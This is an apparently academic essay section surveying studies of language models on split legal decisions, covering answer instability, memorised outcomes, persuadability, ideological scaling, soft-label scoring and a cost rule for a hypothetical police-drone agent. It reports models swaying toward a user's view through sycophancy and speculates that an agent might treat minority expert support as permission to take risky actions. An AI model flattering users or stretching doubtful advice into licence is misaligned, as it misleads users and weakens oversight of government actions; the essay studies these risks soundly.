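An earlier study of divided judges found a figure far below 91%. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 decisions in which a US federal appeals court had split two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 model reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with instructions to change the names of people and organisations, make the two arguments equally strong and give no hint of who had won. They then asked three models from 2024 which party should win. They put each question to each model 20 times, for 10,000 calls per model, and set the temperature to 0 to remove as much randomness as possible.

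| Model | Agreed with the court | Questions on which its answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.88% | 43.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.89% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.44% | 50.4% |

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that the first two models did slightly better than chance and the third did worse. Their margin of error, about one percentage point, treats the 10,000 calls as independent. But the 20 calls about each case mostly give the same answer, so the effective sample size is closer to 500 and the margin closer to four points. With that wider margin, none of the three results clearly differs from chance.

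The changing answers don't seem to reflect the division among the judges. The judges split two to one on every one of these questions, so a model that matched them would side with the court in about 13 of 20 calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all 20 times on 89.4% of the questions, and it sided with the court little more than half the time. Based on these figures, its soft accuracy against the judges' votes is between 0.51 and 0.56.

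The other two models changed their answers more often, but mostly on different questions. The correlations between the models' stability on the 500 questions ranged from only 0.12 to 0.18. If the instability came mainly from closely balanced law, the models should have changed their answers on the same questions. Small differences in how servers carry out the calculations may explain some of the instability.

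A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in either answer. The two answers gave different weight to the arguments. In one free speech case, all three models sometimes answered yes and sometimes no when asked whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary, a question on which two competent lawyers might also differ.

Newer models may well be steadier. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, changed its answer on 14 (28%) of the 50 questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave it, even though its temperature was fixed at 1. GPT-4o changed its answer on 43% of the full set.

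### Why one figure is 91% and the other about 50%

Memory may explain the gap between the two studies, both of which asked models about cases that had divided American judges. LePhilBench attributes its 91% to the models' memory of the cases. Its prompt told the models not to use the actual outcome, but a model can't reliably set aside what it has learned. The case summaries came from Oyez, a public Supreme Court website. LePhilBench withheld the justice's name but does not describe disguising the case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed the names because they assumed that the models had seen the original decisions.

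The publicity Supreme Court cases receive probably adds to the effect. Newspapers, textbooks and later judgments repeat what the Court decided, so many of these outcomes will appear repeatedly in a model's training data. Most two-to-one appeals get far less attention, so a model would be less likely to have memorized who won, even with the names left in.

A Supreme Court ruling also changes the law, which makes the 91% harder to interpret. A model that has learned current law should match the Court's ruling on a question it has settled, whether or not the model memorized the case. Its answer would state the law correctly but would be misleading about how divided the judges were. Appeals court decisions bind fewer courts, so learning current law helps a model less in matching them.

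Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked for summaries with equally strong arguments for each side, which may have removed whatever made the winning side more convincing to the judges, who had read the full record. The three models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, much more often than they agreed with the court. Many summaries may have accidentally favored one party, and the models may have followed. Similar training could also explain the agreement.

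The LePhilBench models are also about two years newer and presumably better at law, but there is a little evidence that this is not the main reason. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* gave 15 split appeals to models from 2025, using the same method of summarising and renaming. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases, and that party had actually won in only six of them. The count was five of 11 for GPT-5.1 and six of 12 for Gemini 3 Pro. The sample is very small and the models read arguments written by other AI systems, but these results look closer to 50% than to 91%.

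To test whether the models had memorized the Court's rulings, researchers could disguise the 110 LePhilBench cases and ask the same ten models again. If agreement with the Court fell sharply, the earlier agreement was probably due to memorization. Cases decided after the models finished training would be a better test, because the models could not have memorized the outcomes.

### What happens when one advocate is better

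The persuadability study tested how far a model's decision depends on who argues the case. It used five split decisions each from US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Four models acted as advocates and wrote a total of 1,200 arguments, for both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges. Each read the facts and one argument for each party, always written by different advocates, and named a winner.

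Since every advocate argued for both sides equally often, a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. For two advocates who meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of those contests, the study defines persuadability as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

This is the distance from an even result, so a value of 0.2 means the better advocate won 70% of contests. The table gives the better advocate's win rate in each judge's most lopsided pair, and the share of decisions that changed when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments.

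| Model acting as judge | Better advocate's win rate | Decision changed when the order changed | Most common answer, with no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long reasoning | 73% | 18% | 97% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 72% |

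The last column shows how often a model gave its usual answer when it saw only the facts and the legal issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly consistent under that condition, but swapping the order of the arguments changed nearly one in five of its decisions.

GPT-5 nano appears to be the hardest to persuade, but the other columns suggest that it could hardly tell the arguments apart. In a separate trial, the researchers gave each model a single argument against its earlier answer. GPT-5 nano changed its answer 82% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when given only the new argument, but 55% when the conversation also included its earlier answer. The researchers attributed this to a trained tendency to agree with the user.

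No human judges took part, so the study can't show whether models are easier to sway than people. Two law graduates did compare 180 pairs of arguments for persuasiveness, but they agreed on only 100 of them, with a kappa of 0.116. Like the models, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, but the models also consistently rated GPT-4o the worst, and neither graduate did.

The result means that a model's answer distribution on the drone question depends partly on the briefing. If the test materials include a well-written argument for a warrant and a clumsy one against it, the model may move toward "yes" and match the panel's (0.67, 0.33) by chance. Running each question with the arguments in both orders and averaging the results would help. The newest models may be less sensitive to order, since the best 2025 models were already much less sensitive than the small ones.

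### Models and justices on one scale

Political scientists often describe a divided court by placing its judges on a line from liberal to conservative. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put language models on the same line. They collected 1,749 Supreme Court matters from 2006 to 2026, told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge, and recorded which side it chose. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates positions from who votes with whom. In its standard form, the probability that voter j chooses side A in case i is

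Φ(βᵢθⱼ − αᵢ)

where θⱼ is the voter's position on the line, αᵢ and βᵢ describe how the case divides people, and Φ converts any number into a probability. The researchers fixed the direction of the line by placing Antonin Scalia at the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg at the liberal end.

The chart shows 15 justices and 32 models, and every model is to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B are among the closest to the centre. The most liberal models are to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson. They include Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model whose answers changed with the order of the options, so its position may reflect confusion as much as ideology. The chart also puts Neil Gorsuch nearer the centre than Roberts, which would surprise most people who follow the Court. 305 of the 1,749 matters have no recorded votes by individual justices, so they can't help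 compare the models with the justices.

In a second analysis, however, most models agreed with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans at similar rates, partly because many of the Court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so.

The role assigned in the prompt also affects a model's answers. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer a policy survey as ordinary voters, every model's answers fell on the Democratic side. For three model families, they surveyed both the raw version and the version trained to follow instructions. The raw versions were mostly near the political centre, but the trained versions had all moved left, close to the average strong Democrat. The experiment did not use court cases, but it suggests that a developer's later training can shift a model's views considerably.

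A model's position on a political scale is weak evidence of how closely it matches the spread of opinion on a given question, because a model could sit exactly at a panel's average and still be certain of every answer. The scale is more useful as a warning that a model's errors against a panel's soft labels may consistently favour one political side. Averaging over more questions won't remove such errors.

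### Vote shares, survey answers and training data

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared the spread of models' answers with the spread of the justices' votes in 32 prominent Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. Some of its researchers also worked on the European split-vote study. Each of eight models answered every case 30 times, across six wordings of the prompt. The study used the share of answers that supported the Court's decision as the model's distribution for that case.

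The researchers compared these shares with the justices' votes and with a survey that asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. In one case, the Court stopped New York from limiting attendance at religious services during the pandemic. Of the people surveyed, 53.6% agreed with the Court, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

The researchers also searched five large public collections of training text for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the ruling. The models' answers tended to match this text more closely than they matched the views of the survey respondents. Two versions of OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with their own training collection. Most models had no significant correlation with the survey respondents. Llama 3 70B was an exception, with a correlation of 0.48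 with Democrats and 0.53 with an approximation of its training data, but the difference between those two figures could easily be chance.

This design comes closest to scoring against soft labels, but a correlation doesn't measure how far the model's shares are from the justices'. Suppose the justices' support for three rulings was 0.56, 0.67 and 0.78, and a model's output gave 0.06, 0.17 and 0.28. The correlation is 1, although the model's figure for every ruling is below half and its soft accuracy is only 0.50. The justices' shares also cover a narrow range, because more than half of them nearly always support a ruling. That narrow range, with a sample of 32 cases, makes a real relationship hard to detect.

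Xu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that training after the initial phase shifts political leanings only slightly, which seems to conflict with the large shift that Aldahoul and colleagues found. Both results may hold, since a model's average position can move while its pattern of stronger and weaker support across issues stays the same. But the eight models date from 2021 to 2024, and developers now do much more of this later training, so the link between a model's answers and the text it was first trained on may be weaker today.

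### Asking the same question nine ways

All of these comparisons assume that a model has a fairly stable answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested this assumption in *Prompting from the bench* (2025) with 138 invented insurance disputes, each about whether an ordinary speaker would think a policy covered a loss. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine formats. Some formats swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some offered options A and B, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered. They read each model's answer from the probabilities of its first word.

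Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment in all nine formats. The larger instruction-trained Llama model's rate of "covered" judgments changed by 46 percentage points when the statement it was asked to agree with was worded negatively.

That headline figure makes the better models look worse than they were. Some of the question formats would confuse many people too, such as asking whether you disagree that John is not covered. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 of the 138 disputes. Several of the other models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and three gave one answer to every dispute in the plain yes-or-no format. Current models would very likely be more consistent, but this needs checking.

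The study also had judgments from about 30 members of the public per dispute, which allows a comparison with a real spread of opinion. GPT-4 matched the public best. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who said "covered" (R² = 0.60). With the best possible cut-off, those probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered".

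The fitted line behind that result shows how overconfident GPT-4 was. If its probabilities had matched the public's split, the share of people saying "covered" would have risen from 0% to 100% as GPT-4 went from certain of "not covered" to certain of "covered". On the fitted line, that share rises only from about 30% to about 82%.

Errors on individual disputes could be much larger. In one dispute, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from a burst pipe or faulty appliance. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 gave "covered" a much higher probability than "not covered". Assuming those two answers had all of its probability, its soft accuracy on that dispute was about 0.25.

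Purushothama and colleagues chose lay people because they were studying ordinary meaning, so their study can't show whether constitutional scholars would be closer to the models or further away. Scholars might be closer because they wrote some of the text that the models learned from.

### Measuring distance from a panel

The results for current models measure agreement with a court, position on a political scale, and how steady the answers are. None of the six studies measured the distance between a model's answers and a scholar panel's soft labels on constitutional questions. LegalBERT's distance of 0.41 from the European judges on split votes is a similar measurement, but LegalBERT is a small model trained on the same court's cases.

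How often a model agrees with a court doesn't show how much probability it gives each side. A model that sides with the Supreme Court 91% of the time could give the side it picks a probability of 0.6 in every case, or 0.99. Only 0.6 would be close to a panel that split six to three. Repeated calls at a temperature of 0 don't reveal the difference, because that setting suppresses the less likely answer.

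Most of the materials for a direct test already exist. A tester could sample each model many times, as Xu and colleagues did, vary the wording and the order of the options, and report soft accuracy. The expert panel would be the main expense. An invented case such as the drone over the garden would work better than a famous one, since no court has decided it and no model can have memorised the result.

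## Whether a model should match the spread of opinion

Suppose a model has to give probabilities for how one of the nine scholars, drawn at random, answers the drone question. Under a log score, the model receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the scholar's actual answer. Its expected score is highest when it gives the panel's own distribution, (0.67, 0.33). This is a good argument for matching the panel when the task is to predict scholars, but it doesn't automatically apply when the task is to say what the law is or to decide whether to launch a drone.

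### The best forecast of a scholar

If a randomly drawn scholar gives answer k with probability pₖ, a model with the distribution q has an expected log score of

S(q) = Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

Compared with a model that gives the panel's own shares, it falls short by

S(p) − S(q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

For any positive number x, ln x ≤ x − 1, and the two sides are equal only when x = 1. Setting x = qₖ / pₖ and summing over the answers that at least one scholar chose gives

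Σₖ pₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ) ≤ Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ) ≤ 0

The shortfall is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Not every score rewards a model for matching the panel. Suppose the tester computed soft accuracy against one randomly drawn scholar at a time and averaged the results. A model that matched the panel would average 0.67² + 0.33², or about 0.56, while a model certain of "yes" would average 0.67. To avoid rewarding false certainty, the tester has to compare the model with the whole panel's shares at once.

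If the drone question has a right answer, a model that states the law gets the best expected log score by giving the probability that "yes" is right, which is usually not the share of scholars who say so. Suppose both answers looked equally likely before the vote, and each scholar is independently right 60% of the time. A six-to-three vote then makes "yes" (0.6 / 0.4)³ ≈ 3.4 times as likely as "no", a probability of 77%. If each scholar is right 70% of the time, the probability is 93%. It equals the panel's 67% only if each scholar is right about 56% of the time. Real scholars share teachers and books, so their votes aren't independent and are weaker evidence than this calculation assumes. If Hart was right about hard cases, the question may not have a right answer yet, and then there is no such probability to estimate.

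### Acting on a divided panel

Suppose a police department photographs 300 gardens like this one in a year. An agent that chose at random in the panel's proportions would search about 100 of them without a warrant, each time against the majority's reading. An agent that always applied for a warrant would make no such searches. Yet a tester who scored their conduct by soft accuracy would give the random agent 1.00 and the careful one 0.67.

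Choosing at random isn't a sensible hedge either. Its expected value is an average of the values of flying and waiting, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.

A decision rule needs the stakes as well as the probabilities. Let p be the probability that flying without a warrant is unconstitutional, g the gain if the flight is lawful, and c the cost if it isn't, both measured against waiting for a warrant. Flying is worthwhile only if

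(1 − p)g > pc, or equivalently p < g / (g + c)

If the loss from an unconstitutional act is four times the gain from a lawful one, the agent should refrain whenever p, the probability that the act is unconstitutional, exceeds 20%. The table uses the panel's share as a rough estimate of p and sets the gain at 1.

| Scholars who say a warrant is necessary | p | Expected value of flying without one | What the agent should do |
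|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 0.11 | +0.44 | Fly |
| 2 of 9 | 0.22 | −0.11 | Get a warrant |
| 3 of 9 | 0.33 | −0.67 | Get a warrant |
| 6 of 9 | 0.67 | −2.33 | Get a warrant |

An agent that followed the majority would fly in the cases in the second and third rows. It needs an estimate of how large the minority is, even though it shouldn't divide its own actions in the same proportions. This is probably the best practical reason to want a model that can predict how experts divide.

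Near the threshold, the agent's decision can depend on how the tester turns votes into a probability. If each scholar is independently right 60% of the time, two votes out of nine for a warrant mean a p of about 12%, rather than the 22% given by the share of votes, and the agent would fly.

The stakes matter just as much. If a child is missing and a lawful flight would do four times as much good as an unlawful one would do harm, the threshold for not flying rises to an 80% chance that the flight is unlawful. The agent should then fly even though six of the nine scholars think it needs a warrant.

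Some lawyers would reject the rule because it lets the police trade a constitutional protection for convenience, which they might say is never permissible. But an agent that refused to take any risk of acting unconstitutionally could hardly act at all, since somebody objects to almost everything a government does. If a person thinks a violation is 99 times as bad as a lawful flight is good, the rule gives a threshold of 1%, which is close to a prohibition. The ratio can't be derived mathematically, and a legislature has a better claim to set it than a software company or a police department.

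### When the majority is wrong or changes its mind

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), all nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that Congress could stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held by six votes to three that this protection is unconstitutional and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision. A soft label (valid, invalid) made from the justices' votes on the protection would have moved from (1, 0) to (0.33, 0.67).

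The FTC has gained a great deal of power since 1935, which could explain some of the change. But the majority said that the agency exercised executive power even then. So the six justices in the majority think the nine who decided the 1935 case were wrong, and the dissenters disagree.

A defender of soft labels can reply that a share of votes isn't meant to represent the truth, and that it at least gives a minority view some credit, which an answer key doesn't. This defence is weaker when the experts are unanimous. In 1935, a model that gave the 2026 answer would have scored zero under either method. A test based on expert opinion can't identify a model that understands the law better than every expert. That limitation seems tolerable for a government agent, because few people would want a police drone to act on a theory that no scholar holds.

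Expert labels can also go out of date when the law changes. Until 24 June 2022, the US Constitution protected abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* then overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973), so a label collected that May as a statement of binding law was out of date by July. The spread of opinion also depends on the question asked. In *Dobbs*, six of the nine justices voted to uphold Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks, but only five voted to overrule *Roe*. The same nine people therefore split (0.67, 0.33) on the first question and (0.56, 0.44) on the second.

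The dispute over removing agency heads shows that binding law and a good forecast can differ. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, describes the litigation after the president removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board. A district court reinstated her under *Humphrey's Executor*, and the full federal appeals court in Washington relied on the Supreme Court's repeated statements that the decision was still a precedent. But the Supreme Court had refused to extend that precedent in 2010 and 2020, so a good forecaster might have expected the Court to overrule it. An agent advising the government in 2025 should have stated the old rule as the law and added that it might not last. That answer would have lost points on a test that treated predictions as statements of law.

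Testers can deal with much of this by putting a date in every question and polling the panel again after a major ruling. They would also need new questions about issues the ruling leaves open. *Slaughter*, for example, left open whether Congress may protect the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from dismissal.

### Who controls the target

President Trump appointed three of the six justices in the *Slaughter* majority (Common Dreams, *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies*, 2026). The other six justices split three to three on a question about Trump's own power. The case shows how much appointments can change a soft label based on judges' votes. The split is not evidence that anyone voted out of loyalty, since every justice was appointed by a president and confirmed by the Senate.

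A government that chose the scholars on a panel could change the majority answer more easily than it could get around the 20% rule. To change the majority answer on the drone, it would have to replace two of the six scholars who say "yes". To get the flight past the 20% rule, it would have to replace five of them, because only one "yes" vote could remain.

But a ministry could change the cost ratio instead of replacing scholars on the panel. If it declared that an unconstitutional search does less than half as much harm as a lawful one does good, its agent could fly even when six of nine scholars advised against it. The obvious protection is for the legislature to set the ratio in public and for an independent body to draw the panel by lot. The rival methods are no safer, because someone has to write the answer key or grade the reasoning, and a ministry could find one friendly expert more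 easily than five.

### What a headcount leaves out

A vote counts the same whether the scholar is 51% or 99% sure. Suppose six scholars say "yes" and are each 60% sure, while three say "no" and are each 95% sure. The average probability of "yes" is then only 0.42, although "yes" has twice as many votes. Collecting probabilities would record how sure each scholar is, but it would also give more influence to confident scholars, who aren't always the best informed.

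A critic can go further and say that an argument's quality doesn't depend on how many people accept it. A defender can reply that each scholar weighed the arguments before voting, so the count indirectly reflects the reasons. That reply works only for arguments the scholars had seen. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* points out that a fair judge must be open to persuasion by both parties without simply siding with the better advocate. A model trained to reproduce a fixed (0.67, 0.33) would fail the first requirement, because a strong new argument would not change its answer. The tester could show the new argument to both the panel and the model and compare how much their answers change.

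An old principle also holds that courts and officials should treat like cases alike. Two neighbours with identical gardens have a fair complaint if a random number determines which garden the police get a warrant for. This objection seems decisive against an agent that samples its actions. It doesn't apply when a model tells both neighbours how scholars divide and an agent then applies the same rule to both gardens. The cost rule does treat a risk of 19% very differently from one of 21%, a defect it shares with speed limits.

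### The instructed method and the answer

Coan and Surden argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* that telling a model to work out the law for itself, which would avoid the need for a panel, only moves the value judgments elsewhere. For example, they asked two models whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes, stops the governor of Colorado from staying in someone's house without permission. GPT-4 gave a plausible argument that it doesn't, and Claude 3 Opus gave an equally plausible argument that it does. The answer depends on whether "soldier" means only a soldier or extends to other government officials, and each model settled that without the user having to choose.

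Coan and Surden then told the same two models to act as a Supreme Court justice and decide two questions under the law as of 1 June 2022. One came from *Dobbs*. The other, from the 2023 case in which the Court ended race-conscious university admissions, was whether to overrule the precedent that allowed them. Some prompts named no method, while others named a liberal "living constitution" approach or originalism. Under a longer originalist prompt, the original meaning settled a question only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. Otherwise the judge could turn to precedent, moral reasoning and other considerations. The two models gave the same answer to every prompt.

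| Instruction | Are all bans on abortion before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court end race-conscious admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Yes | No |
| Living constitution | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes |

The last cell is doubtful. Coan and Surden's table has "Yes" there, but they write that the models followed precedent on both questions when given the long description, which would make it "No".

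When Coan and Surden gave the models standard counterarguments and asked them to reconsider, both models reversed themselves in all eight cases. Coan and Surden call the exercise an illustration, not a robust experiment, and the models date from 2024. Newer models hold out better against a single opposing argument, but a description of a judge's outlook still changes their answers a good deal, as the justices' profiles did in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*

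When the prompt named no method, the 2024 models followed precedents that the Court had overturned by 2024. They apparently answered according to the date in the prompt, which is mildly encouraging for tests that date their questions.

The admissions result is less encouraging. Coan and Surden report a fairly strong academic consensus that affirmative action is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, yet both models ruled against it when told to apply originalism. Coan and Surden suggest that the models may have linked originalism with conservative politics. So a tester can't safely replace an expert panel by running one model under several methods and weighting the answers by how many scholars favor each method. The model may answer according to the popular image of a method instead of what scholars think it implies.

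Coan and Surden argue that a value judgment removed from one stage of constitutional interpretation turns up at another, for example in the wording of a prompt. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment". Using a model at all is a normative choice that somebody has to justify. They still think models could be useful in routine cases where nearly all judges would agree.

The same law applies to soft labels. A tester who uses them no longer has to say who is right about the drone, but still has to choose the panel and word the question. These choices are easier to defend than a verdict on each case, since the tester can make them in public before seeing any answers. But they aren't neutral, even when a model scores highly for matching the panel.

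### Questions the field leaves open

Researchers who want to preserve disagreement have raised similar doubts about their own work. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) support preserving disagreement but complain that those who do so often leave their value judgments unstated. Researchers don't always say whether a task has a correct answer, whose views would determine it, or whether everyone's view counts equally.

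Labelling tasks can be placed on a range from expert-driven to democratic. Medical labels need people with medical training, while all members of a community have a say in its norms. A constitution belongs at both ends, because it is a technical legal text and also a statement of what a people will accept from its government. Choosing only scholars for the panel puts the task at the expert end. Residents whose gardens the police photograph most often may know something about privacy that the nine scholars don't.

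Another unstated choice is how much disagreement to accept. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which people may reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". Someone testing a model on constitutional questions has to decide in advance which answers to reject, either by requiring a minimum share of votes, as in an acceptance set, or by excluding answers that misread the facts.

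The wording of the question may matter more than lawyers expect. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibits. Scholars might likewise divide differently on "Was this a search of a home?" than on "Did the police violate the constitution?" Fleisig and colleagues also recommend telling annotators what their labels are for. That is fair to the scholars, but those who know their answers could stop the police from flying a drone may start giving cautious advice instead of their view of the law.

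They also observe that models usually produce a single output, however many opinions went into the data. They suggest looking for an output that people who disagree can all accept. If one person wants a reply free of discrimination and another wants a short one, a model can give a reply that is both. Advice to apply for a warrant is an output of this kind, at least when there is time to get one.

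### Scoring reports and conduct separately

Much of the trouble comes from using one number to measure two abilities. A tester could instead ask the model how constitutional scholars divide on the drone and compute soft accuracy on its answer. In a separate task, the tester would put the model in charge of a simulated drone and check whether it follows the cost rule. The table shows four possible agents, with the threshold at 20%.

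| Reported split (yes, no) | Report score | What the agent does | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.33) | 1.00 | Always gets a warrant | Pass |
| (0.67, 0.33) | 1.00 | Flies without one a third of the time | Fail |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.68 | Always gets a warrant | Pass |
| (0.01, 0.99) | 0.34 | Never gets a warrant | Fail |

With two scores, a police department can see that it should prefer the first agent, and that the third is safe to use but shouldn't give legal advice.

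People with different theories of law could accept this. A follower of Dworkin can agree that scholars divide six to three and still insist that three of them are mistaken, since the report describes what scholars think. Someone who agrees with Hart can treat p as the chance that a court would rule against the police. Supporters of answer keys get a conduct test that an agent can clearly fail, and those who would accept any defensible answer get a model whose answers to users include the other side.

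Others would reject the conduct rule, including people who think rights should never be traded off against other goods, although a very high cost ratio might satisfy some of them. People who want an agent to act on its own best reading of the constitution would also reject it, as would a minister who wants a single number to announce.

### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could invent 200 scenarios, ranging from settled law to questions on which scholars are evenly divided, and have 30 scholars answer each one separately. With a pool of 100 scholars, each would answer 60 scenarios, which would take about ten hours at ten minutes per scenario.

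The researchers would then give three copies of the same model different instructions. One copy would act on the answer it thinks most scholars would give. Another would vary its actions in proportion to the split it expects. The third would report the split to its user and follow the cost rule. Each copy would work through the scenarios in a simulated government office, with tools that let it act at once or seek permission first. The researchers would vary the stakes and, in separate conversations, ask each copy how scholars are split.

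The researchers should count unnecessary delays as well as risky acts, because an agent that always asked permission would otherwise look perfect. They also need a judgment that doesn't assume the cost rule is right. Constitutional lawyers and officials who weren't on the panel could read the records without knowing which copy produced them, and say which agent they would let a government use. If one copy acted wrongly in 10% of scenarios and another in 20%, testing each copy on 200 scenarios would detect the difference about four times in five.

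The compromise would lose much of its appeal if these readers liked the third copy no better than the first. A worse result would be that knowing about the split made an agent bolder. A client who wants to go ahead often hears "it's arguable" as permission, and an agent with a task to finish might treat the support of three scholars out of nine the same way. A government that saw this result would do better to test only conduct and leave reports about scholars' views to models that only give advice.
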